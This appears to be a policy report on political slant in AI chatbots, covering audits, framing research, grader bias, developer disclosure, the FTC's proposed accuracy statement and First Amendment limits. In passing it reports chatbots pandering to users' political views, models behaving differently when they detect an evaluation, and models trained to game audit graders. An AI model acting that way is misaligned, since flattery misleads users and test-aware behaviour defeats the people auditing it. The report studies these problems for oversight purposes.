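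The *Post* also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative. DeepSeek gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, and Arya did so in 50%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. On trans rights, it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Elon Musk's public stance, and The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention. An overall score would not show this kind of exception on a single topic.

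A high share of two-sided answers isn't always good. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The Decoder objects that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a test that rewards two-sided answers could reward false balance. The *Post* examined only short answers, which leave less room for a second perspective than a chatbot's usual replies.

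Google responded that Gemini is built to avoid favouring any ideology, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally. OpenAI said ChatGPT is objective by default and that the company works to measure and reduce bias. These replies describe the companies' aims but don't explain why a model meant to be objective gave only one side's arguments in 80% of its answers.

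Another independent audit, by Forum AI, covered more than 3,100 questions on subjects such as politics, healthcare and foreign affairs. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of the answers must have failed without one. The combined figure doesn't show how many of those were slanted and how many only used poor sources.

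A Danish study tested voting advice, a more consequential kind of answer. As the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's election quiz, then asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

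Each recommendation might look reasonable to the voter who received it, and the pattern appears only across many voters. A left–right score could miss it too, because the three favoured parties come from the left, the centre and the right. A separate test of the models' own positions placed them all in the centre or left of centre, which doesn't explain why they recommended Liberal Alliance so often.

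### Wording and the user's politics

A chatbot that gives balanced answers to an auditor may give different ones to users who word their questions differently. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They took neutral questions from national election surveys, then changed the terminology (for instance, from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants"), added assumptions that favoured one side, or told the model about the user.

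Terminology alone moved the models' positions by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, towards the side that typically uses the term. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. One-sided assumptions produced a larger average difference of 1.14 points, but part of that may reflect models agreeing with the assumption rather than changing their position on the policy.

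Models also moved towards a user's ideology when told that the user was liberal or conservative. This had a much larger effect than giving the user's race, gender, age or education. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found similar flexibility in seven open-weight models given 200,000 invented personas to adopt. The larger models covered a wider range of political positions, so a larger model won't necessarily be more consistent.

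Chatbots can adapt to users' politics even when users don't state them. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with different political views and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, without ever naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect emerged quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. Simulated users may signal their politics more clearly than real people do, which would exaggerate the effect.

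Anthropic's 2025 test would miss most of this because it grades one reply to one short prompt. It could even reward the behaviour, since a chatbot that enthusiastically agreed with every user would write equally strong arguments for liberals and conservatives and so score well for even-handedness. OpenAI's test is better in this respect because it penalises replies that amplify the user's stance.

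Auditors could ask each question in several wordings, as several kinds of user, both at the start of a conversation and late in it. They should report how much the slant of the answers varies as well as its average. The average could be neutral even if liberals and conservatives each got their own side's account of the Seattle strike.

### Updates and training to the test

Audit results go out of date quickly. The *Post* tested GPT-5.5 in June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared about ten weeks later, on 3 September. A chatbot's answers can also change without a new model. Anthropic regularly updates Claude's system prompt and says the prompt can make a substantial difference to Claude's answers.

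Companies can also train a model to pass an audit. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. Training on the test is a sensible way to reduce bias, but it makes later results less informative, because a high score may mean that the model is less biased in general or only that it has learned to answer the test questions. Publishing the questions, as Anthropic did, creates the same risk, although it also makes the test easier to check.

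A model trained this way may learn to use phrases that earn high grades. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when used as the grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely said the issue was complex and people disagreed. Training against such a grader would encourage vague answers, which might shift opinions less than a one-sided answer but would also be less informative.

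Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI tracks cases in which a model's written reasoning mentions how it will be graded or rewarded. This tracking isn't specific to political slant, but paired requests, such as "write a persuasive essay arguing that…" followed by the reverse, are easy to recognise as an audit. Auditors can reduce both problems by keeping some questions secret and mixing them with ordinary requests.

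### Biased graders

A model that grades answers for slant may be slanted itself. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. If a grader made the same errors, a company that trained its chatbot on the grader's scores would shift neutral answers to the right and would rarely notice if some moved too far.

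Checking one grader against another gives only limited reassurance. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of their judgements of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But graders will often agree by chance when nearly every pair passes. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. AI graders could also share a bias, since developers train them on much of the same text.

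A better check is to give graders answers whose slant people have already established. Auditors could take a balanced answer, remove the strongest point for one side, and see whether the grader detects the slant. Doing this equally often for liberal and conservative points would show whether the grader misses one kind of slant more than the other.

### Omissions across many answers

Graders can miss an omission when they see only one answer. A summary of the Seattle strike might leave out disruption to residents for lack of space. But if summaries of strikes usually leave out disruption and summaries of tax revolts usually include it, lack of space doesn't explain the difference.

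To find such a pattern, auditors can list the facts that matter before they read the answers, then count how often each one appears. Imagine that they collect 100 answers about strikes and 100 about tax revolts:

| The answer mentions | Strikes | Tax revolts |
|---|---|---|
| The protesters' reasons | 95 | 70 |
| Harm or disruption to other people | 40 | 75 |

Each answer could be fair on its own, but together they favour strikers. The auditors would still need to choose strikes and tax revolts that caused similar disruption, because otherwise the difference between the answers might reflect a difference between the events. They would also have to decide which facts matter, and a one-sided list could hide a slant or make fair answers look slanted.

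Karell and colleagues came close to this method when they checked GPT-4o's summaries of many protests and riots for a pattern of framing across events. Developers mostly test answers about current controversies, so they could easily miss a slant in answers about history.

### From slant scores to opinion shift

Even a perfect slant score would measure only the text, but how far an answer shifts opinion also depends on who reads it, what they already know and whether they finish it. Macmillan-Scott et al. and Bernardelle et al. both say they did not test effects on users, and Digital Trends points out that the *Post*'s test doesn't show any effect on votes.

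It is hard to convert one measure into the other, and nobody could have predicted GPT-4o's effect on opinion from its bias score. Its worst-case score on OpenAI's scale was 0.107, in a test that led the company to describe bias in its models as infrequent and low in severity. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's default summaries shifted opinion by d = 0.14 relative to Wikipedia. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI tested contemporary politics and Shu and colleagues tested two obscure historical events.

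Shu and colleagues' experiment still provides some evidence of a link, because opinions shifted in the direction of the framing. However, the researchers instructed the model to write the two slanted versions, so the experiment can't show how much opinion changes when an audit score rises by a given amount.

Audits have found large differences in perceived slant between companies' models, but Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how models from six companies changed people's views in policy discussions. They tested different models and questions from those in the audits, and some real differences may have been too small for them to detect. Even so, a chatbot with four times the perceived slant does not necessarily shift opinion four times as far.

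A direct test of whether answers with higher slant scores shift opinions more would use answers with a wide range of scores. For example, researchers could collect and score 40 accurate answers to one question, then show each to 500 people and ask for their opinions. With 500 readers per answer, each average would have a random error of about 0.045 standard deviations. If the answers' true effects varied by about 0.1 standard deviations, the experiment could show fairly clearly whether they rose with the scores.

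A trial with 20,000 readers would be expensive for one question, but the results could make later audits much more useful. If omissions predicted opinion shifts and loaded words didn't, auditors would know to count omissions. If no score predicted the shifts, companies would have to keep running reader trials on the most important topics.

### What an audit rule would have to settle

If a rule only required companies to audit their chatbots for slant, they could choose an easy test. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* argues that, without better tools, technology executives effectively decide their models' political direction. U.S. federal purchasing rules let agencies ask for bias tests but don't set a failing score.

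Someone other than the company should choose at least some of the questions. But outsiders don't know what users ask, so the company could supply a sample of real questions with personal details removed, and an independent body could select from them. People from different political parties should review the selection. Anthropic says it is working with three outside organisations on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement at any time.

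The rule would also have to say when an audit expires. A sensible minimum would be an audit before each new model is released and after any substantial change to the system prompt, with smaller samples in between to catch changes the company didn't announce. An audit of 200 topics, with five wordings, three kinds of user and ten repeats, would need 30,000 answers. A model could grade them, with people checking a sample.

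An audit should test the chatbot as people use it. Anthropic reports scores both with and without its system prompt, which shows how much the result depends on the prompt. OpenAI left web search out of its 2025 test because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. A public audit should include web search, since the choice of sources can also slant an answer. If the chatbot adapts to what users have told it, the audit should also cover accounts with long conversation histories.

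Companies should publish scores for each topic, including their direction and how much they vary between repeats, along with the grader's instructions and the exact version of the chatbot tested. Publishing the answers too would be even more useful, because a critic who thought the audit rewarded false balance could then score them by a different standard. Auditors would have to withhold any secret questions still in use, but they could release those questions and their answers after replacing them.

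## Disclosing how developers steer answers

An audit can show that a chatbot's answers lean one way, but not why. The cause may be steering, which means that the developer deliberately shaped the model's answers through training, instructions or filters. If developers disclosed how they steer their models, that alone would not change the answers, but critics could challenge particular choices, and companies might drop rules they would be embarrassed to publish.

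### What a developer could disclose

Published behaviour rules state how a company wants its model to answer. They don't show whether the model follows them, but critics can use them to hold the company to its own standard. For example, if the rules require covering all the main views, a critic can cite them when the chatbot's account of the Seattle strike leaves out the disruption.

System instructions, or system prompts, are short and take effect at once, so publishing them is one of the simplest ways to expose deliberate slant. Anthropic publishes the instructions for its Claude apps. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after the chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publication didn't prevent Grok from producing antisemitic posts two months later, but it helped outsiders explain the failure by letting them read the new line that permitted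 "politically incorrect" claims.

Training aims are harder to disclose because models learn them from huge numbers of examples. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a summary of the Seattle strike that opens with the workers' solidarity. Because that opening scores higher, the chatbot may learn to use it almost every time, turning a mild preference among raters into a consistent slant.

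A developer could disclose who the raters were, what instructions they had and how often they disagreed. In 2022 OpenAI described the roughly 40 contractors who helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It surveyed some of them about their nationality, age and education, but reported nothing about their politics. Developers now also use models as raters and could publish the rules those models apply.

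Finally, a company could disclose slants it has found in its own tests. Of these disclosures, only this one describes the answers themselves.

### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 versions prohibited models from pursuing an agenda of their own, and counted selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as ways of steering a user. On topics with several perspectives, models were supposed to describe the significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, which is close to Wikipedia's neutrality rule.

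In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That may be a better way to train a model, but values are harder for outsiders to check. A critic can show that an answer omitted a major view much more easily than that it failed to respect human agency.

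Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares the model's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. The constitution also rejects false balance, so Claude should state well-supported facts plainly even when they are unwelcome.

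Anthropic gives more attention than OpenAI's 2025 rules did to the effect of one model talking with millions of people. It wants Claude to be careful about promoting its own views because small nudges could make opinion across society more uniform. It also treats influence that Claude would be reluctant to disclose as a warning sign of manipulation. That test works for deliberate tactics but is less useful for the order of facts in a summary, which a model may have no reason to classify as influence.

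Both companies let users ask for the case for one side, and neither says which facts about a strike an answer must include. The rules also describe aims that training may not achieve, as the *Washington Post*'s results for GPT-5.5 suggest.

### The comparison with Wikipedia

Shu and colleagues contrast the opacity of chatbots with Wikipedia's public edit history. If an editor changes "shutdown" to "work stoppage" in the article on the Seattle strike, anyone can see the old and new wording, the time of the change, the account that made it and often a short explanation. Other editors can dispute the change on a public discussion page or reverse it.

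Nobody can trace a chatbot's use of "work stoppage" in this way. The model generates each answer afresh, and what makes one phrase more likely than another is spread across billions of numbers. The nearest equivalent would be a dated log of changes to the behaviour rules, system instructions and training methods, with a reason for each change. If the company also kept old versions available, researchers could ask each one about the strike, find out when a slant appeared, and look for a likely cause in the log.

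Even a complete log would give readers less power than Wikipedia does. Someone who notices that an article leaves out the strike's effect on residents can add it herself, while a chatbot user can only complain to the company. Transparency hasn't made Wikipedia neutral, since several studies find a modest liberal lean. An edit history records what people added and removed, so readers can't use it to find a fact that nobody thought to include.

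### The FTC's case against undisclosed steering

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed treating some undisclosed steering as illegal deception. The idea came from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order directed the agency to explain how federal law would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models".

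The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had approved a draft policy statement by two votes to none and released it on 1 July 2026. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, with comments due by the end of the month. In late August the register's entry still described it as a proposed statement. Even a final version would create no new legal duties, because a policy statement only explains how an agency intends to apply existing law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls it a "curious step" to seek public comment on a policy statement.

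To prove deception under the existing law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, the FTC must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The statement applies this test to chatbots.

PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC quotes marketing in which Anthropic calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". From such phrases, and from AI's general appeal as a tool for solving problems, the FTC infers a promise that each system aims for the best output that technology and resources allow.

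The FTC then argues that consumers believe this promise. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the agency cites a finding that people accept AI outputs without fact-checking them more than 90% of the time. If a company secretly trains its model to pursue a different goal, those people are relying on a false impression. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency thinks this matters because consumers might pay for a service that doesn't work as advertised or rely on worse answers.

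A company can avoid the problem by disclosing that it steers answers. An extract in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says the company would have to make clear that it prioritises objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect. A sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and the further the model departs from expectations, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. By that standard, publishing a long document like the Model Spec probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because few users will read it.

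Although the statement is about accuracy, its reasoning could cover an answer with no false sentences, because the alleged deception is in what the company says about its product. Suppose a company advertised a history tutor as impartial but secretly told it to stress the Seattle strikers' solidarity and leave out the disruption. A student could be misled about the tutor even if every fact in its answer was correct.

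### Whether companies made that promise

Sayyed (2026), a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, offers the most detailed criticism that also accepts part of the FTC's case. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, he agrees that people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know when it is designed to pursue objectives they wouldn't expect. He also supports the FTC's standard for disclosures and its view that good motives don't excuse deception.

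But Sayyed doubts that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" promise anything specific. US law generally treats vague boasts as puffery, which reasonable people don't take literally. He argues that if the FTC thinks consumers hear a promise about training objectives, it should produce surveys or similar evidence for each company. The 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots, but they could still expect a model to balance accuracy against safety and tone.

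The FTC could test this fairly easily by showing people a company's advertisements, asking what they think the chatbot is designed to do, and then asking whether a particular instruction would surprise them. People might object to a hidden instruction to favour strikers but expect an instruction to avoid insulting strikers.

There is also little evidence that companies steer answers in the way the FTC fears. Sayyed notes that the main support for the "historical injustices" example is one Fox News report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. He suggests that the FTC use its power to demand information from companies before it finalises the statement.

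Other groups want the FTC to abandon its proposed policy statement. Consumer Federation of America's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that the agency is exceeding the powers Congress gave it and serving a political agenda. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, also calls for withdrawal. By contrast, FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because people increasingly get their information from them. That argument is sound even if one disagrees with the FTC's examples.

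### Colorado's law

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act is the FTC's main example of a state law that could force companies to deceive people. The original version required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, including outputs that unintentionally disadvantage some groups. xAI sued in April 2026, and later that month a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law.

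Colorado replaced the law in May with rules on disclosure and consumer rights for automated decisions, so *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes the rules at the centre of the FTC's proposal as already repealed. The FTC acknowledged the change but said the new law "poses many of the same concerns" because an AI company could still be liable when its customers' use of a model leads to discrimination.

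Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to summarise job applications. The developer worries that mentioning career breaks will disadvantage women, so it instructs the model to leave out the breaks. Each summary is accurate but omits something the employer might have wanted to know. Under the FTC's theory, the developer may have deceived the employer unless it disclosed the instruction, even if it was trying to comply with state law.

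The FTC concludes that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that it requires such deception. Sayyed replies that the developer can obey both laws by omitting the career breaks and telling the employer that it has done so. This seems right, because the FTC accepts that disclosure can prevent deception. Arnold & Porter note that the agency could still argue that the state law obstructs federal policy by pushing developers towards changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court has ruled on the theory.

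The new Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that companies will get the final rules only shortly before then. The state attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

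### What counts as accurate

The FTC's theory works best when a question has one correct answer. If a developer steers its chatbot to give the wrong date for the Seattle strike, anyone can check the answer against the record. It is much harder to judge whether an answer puts too much weight on solidarity.

ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) illustrates the difficulty by comparing three chatbots' lists of the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three lists included Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King Jr., but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of the lists is wrong, and no fact-check could show which is best. A summary of a historical event involves dozens of similar choices.

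Sayyed would limit enforcement to claims that people can verify, such as that a system consulted the sources it named or followed a stated constraint. The FTC could then act against a company that promised to cover the main views on a subject but told its model to omit one. It couldn't punish a company just because officials disliked an answer's emphasis. This means the FTC couldn't act on many slanted answers, but it also wouldn't have to decide how much of a summary of a strike should be about the strikers.

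Users' expectations also depend on the product. ACT, a technology industry group, wants the FTC to consider each system's stated purpose, audience and disclosures. Users of a chatbot advertised as a conservative commentator expect a slant that would surprise them in a school history tool.

### Separating steering from ordinary training

After its initial training, a model only continues text in likely ways and repeats whatever patterns its data contain. Developers have to train it further to answer questions reliably, admit uncertainty and stop flattering users, so if all such training counts as steering, every chatbot is steered. ZwillGen argues that the FTC has misunderstood how developers build models. The FTC's statement seems to assume that a model gives accurate, neutral answers until someone interferes.

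The objection is strong against the idea of an untouched model, but the FTC only has to compare a company's promises with its instructions to the model. A secret instruction to praise strikers would conflict with a promise of impartiality even if the model had never been neutral.

The harder cases involve instructions that serve several aims. A developer might tell raters to prefer answers that "treat marginalised groups with respect", wanting only to prevent insults, but raters could also start to favour sympathetic accounts of the 1968 student protests. The FTC accepts that models have multiple objectives and that users often expect this, but concedes in a footnote that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw". A company reading the FTC's statement wouldn't know whether it had to disclose the instruction.

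Sayyed adds that the FTC treats developers' objectives inconsistently. Its examples of improper objectives include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while it exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce speech that the Constitution doesn't protect. Yet a hidden safety refusal also keeps users from getting what they asked for. He wants one rule for every objective, whatever its politics, and warns that favouring some viewpoints would invite free-speech challenges. That rule would also cover a chatbot whose owner secretly told it to match his own conservative views.

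### Whether reducing discrimination reduces accuracy

The FTC treats efforts to avoid unequal effects on different groups as a threat to accuracy, but its critics argue that such work often makes systems more accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition systems, which learned mostly from pictures of white men and made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. Developers reduced those mistakes with better training data. Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center says in the center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that removing bias makes AI systems "more accurate, not less".

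That is true when the aim is to reduce errors for a group the system serves badly, but not always when the aim is to equalise results. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in one group and 40 in the other would repay. A perfect system would approve exactly those people. If a rule required 50 approvals in each group, the system would have to reject 10 people who would repay and approve 10 who wouldn't. With 20 wrong decisions out of 200, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 90%.

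The repayment records may reflect unfair treatment, for instance if lenders charged the second group higher interest. Predictions that match such records would be accurate in a narrow sense but would carry past unfairness into new decisions.

If a chatbot's accounts of race riots usually leave out the victims, an instruction to include them makes the accounts more informative, but an instruction to cover only the victims slants them. A policy that condemned both instructions for pursuing "equity" would discourage the first, which is a useful correction.

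### Slant that nobody intended

Disclosure rules like the FTC's apply to what a developer meant to do. Latent bias may reflect no objective at all, so a company could disclose every instruction it wrote and still leave users unaware of a slant. The Seattle summary could come to favour the strikers in several ways:

| Cause of the slant | What the developer could disclose | Does the FTC's theory apply? |
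|---|---|---|
| A system instruction says to stress solidarity | The instruction | Yes, if hidden from users who expect neutrality |
| Rating guidelines favour sympathy for workers | The guidelines | Probably |
| Raters happen to prefer the sympathetic version | Who the raters were and how often they disagreed | Probably not |
| The training text contains more union accounts than employers' accounts | A description of the training text | Probably not |

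In the last two rows, the developer might not know about the slant. It could truthfully report that it gave no instruction to favour strikers, which might reassure users who ought to be cautious. Disclosing the raters' politics or the mix of training texts would provide clues, but nobody can reliably predict from them how a model will describe a particular strike.

The FTC's rule that motives don't matter doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to deliberate steering. A company can't excuse such steering by pointing to good intentions. The FTC's statement excludes hallucinations, the false claims that models make because of technical limits. An unintended slant resembles a hallucination in that nobody chose it.

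The theory sorts slants by the developer's purpose, so it gives no clear answer when a company discovers a slant and releases the model anyway. If tests show that a model routinely omits the disruption that strikes cause, a critic could call its release a design choice. The company could reply that it had found no way to fix the problem without making other answers worse.

Older consumer protection rules offer a simpler approach. Arnold & Porter explain that hallucinations alone wouldn't break the law under the FTC's theory, but misleading people about how often they happen might. The same reasoning could apply to slant. A company that advertises objective answers needs evidence for that claim, whatever the source of any slant. ZwillGen recommends this approach, known as substantiation, in place of the FTC's new theory.

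The FTC has already used it against Workado, a company that sold an AI detector. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. The agency didn't have to show that Workado wanted its detector to fail. Similarly, if a company claimed that its chatbot covered both sides of political questions, a regulator could ask for the test results. But a company that makes no claims about balance has nothing to substantiate.

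### Publishing measured slant

Requiring developers to publish measurements of slant in their chatbots' answers would close that loophole. It would also cover latent bias, because slant can be measured whatever its cause. Counts of what answers on a subject include, such as how often summaries of strikes and of tax revolts mention disruption, would be more useful than the overall scores that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish.

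Such figures let a critic dispute the list of facts or repeat the test. They also make it unnecessary to call the model "left-wing", a label that depends on where the political centre is.

For a few important topics, the company could add results from reader trials, but these can depend on the baseline. GPT-4o's default summaries produced a significant liberal shift compared with Wikipedia, but not compared with the midpoint between the two slanted versions. A company that published only the second comparison would be selecting facts the way a slanted answer does. A disclosure rule should therefore require the company to choose its baseline texts before the trial and report the results for all of them.

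As with any audit, outsiders should choose some of the subjects tested. If knowing about a slant makes a company easier to sue, its lawyers may not want anyone to test for it. Regulators could counter this by giving some legal protection to companies that publish bad results and try to correct the problem.

The figures would probably be more useful in a public report than beside every answer. Notices about a source's political lean can make people resist accurate information, and a user with a question about Seattle is unlikely to study a table of omission rates. Journalists, researchers and organisations choosing a chatbot for schools have more reason to read such a table. A school could ask the developer to correct the chatbot's summaries of strikes, or choose a chatbot with a better record on history.

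## Legal limits on regulating accurate speech

Governments could require some of these safeguards, including published measurements of slant, but only where the law lets them regulate accurate statements. Most laws on harmful speech target falsehoods. In the United States, the First Amendment also limits what officials can do about speech that is true but one-sided. The European Union can do more, but its rules mostly apply when an answer causes serious harm, influences a purchase or comes from a very large service.

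### Whose speech a chatbot's answer is

A language model has no speech rights, so a company defending its chatbot's answers has to show that a person's or an organisation's rights are at stake. The company can point to its own rights as the developer or to its users' rights.

The developer's First Amendment claim rests on the choices it made in building the model. In joint comments to the FTC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that developers make expressive judgements when they decide what to train a model on, what to reward and how to instruct it. They note that courts have protected search results and video games, whose content varies with what the player does. In the search case, *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), writers in New York complained that the Chinese search engine Baidu left out pro-democracy material, and a federal judge held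 that the First Amendment protected that selection. A chatbot company could make the same argument about an account of the Seattle strike that left out the disruption.

Users have a separate right to receive information, regardless of who or what produced it. They also write the prompts, so part of the exchange is their own speech. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as speech works better than letting the government decide what a model may produce.

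Latent bias weakens the developer's claim. If a chatbot praises the strikers only because its raters happened to like that version, the praise is hard to describe as the company's message. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned in 2024 whether a platform that lets a language model decide which posts to remove is still expressing a human choice. But even if the developer had no claim, users would keep their right to read the answer, and a rule correcting the slant would still require officials to decide the right emphasis.

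Lower courts have not settled the matter. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the companion service Character.AI's output as speech. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose rejected motions from several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a highly critical account, reports that the court protected decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it. That distinction would be hard to apply to chatbots, because an answer leaves out some facts and promotes others in the same few sentences.

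OpenAI faces a similar dispute over a shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A court could agree with her without letting a state regulate how a chatbot describes a strike. Suits over deaths allege specific injuries, and the law has long allowed some liability for speech that helps someone commit a crime.

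### Moody v. NetChoice

The most relevant Supreme Court decision, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerns social media laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021. The laws restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts, and Texas defended its law as a way to correct feeds that it thought were skewed against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts, and that government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".

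A law requiring every chatbot to cover the main views on the Seattle strike would have much the same aim as the Texas law. Its supporters could argue that a few companies now answer questions for hundreds of millions of people. The Court rejected a similar argument in 1974, when Florida said it could make newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised because newspapers had become local monopolies. *Moody* expressly allows government to respond to concentration with competition law.

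*Moody* leaves some room for argument, because the Court did not consider feeds that respond only to users' behaviour or decide how the First Amendment applies to AI training. A state might also try to treat a chatbot's advice as a professional service, like a doctor's or a lawyer's. That became harder in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, a challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. Sayyed reads the decision as confirming that rules aimed at a viewpoint are presumptively unconstitutional, even when they govern licensed professionals speaking to one client.

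The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Public Knowledge and its co-authors oppose the FTC's proposal but accept that the 2025 order on "woke AI" may well be lawful when applied to models that federal agencies buy.

### What companies can be made to disclose

Disclosure rules do not change a chatbot's answer, but they still require the company to speak. Courts judge many such rules by a test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement said clients would owe no fees if they lost but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require the missing information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial". Under *Zauderer*, a disclosure rule must also be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

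The Court limited the more lenient *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost abortion services. The notice was accurate, but the test did not apply because the notice concerned a controversial subject and services the clinics did not provide. A compelled statement can therefore be unlawful even if it is true.

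Under these cases, a law that forced a company to display a directional warning such as "this chatbot leans left" would probably fail, because the warning is a contested judgement, whereas an authorship label is a plain fact about the product. In 2015, an appeals court struck down a comparable Securities and Exchange Commission requirement that companies state that their products had not been found to be "conflict free". The court objected to making a company publicly condemn itself.

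Disclosure of system instructions is easier to require. Public Knowledge and its co-authors think such a rule might survive a legal challenge because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't make the developer take a side. They also cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system instructions. The three groups are more cautious about requiring companies to disclose test results, because many benchmarks don't reliably measure what their names suggest. For now, they would use test results only to support claims that companies choose to make.

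Mandatory audits of slant are therefore legally risky. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A state law requiring a company to report how many of its chatbot's answers were "biased" could meet the same objection. Requiring counts of how often answers mention specified facts would be safer, but a company could still object that the choice of facts carried a political message, especially if officials had written the list.

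### Advertising and the answers it sells

The FTC has the most power over commercial speech, which at its core only proposes a sale. The Supreme Court has also treated some informational material as commercial. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), it held that a condom manufacturer's pamphlets about venereal disease were commercial speech because they were advertisements, they referred to a product, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. None of these facts was enough alone.

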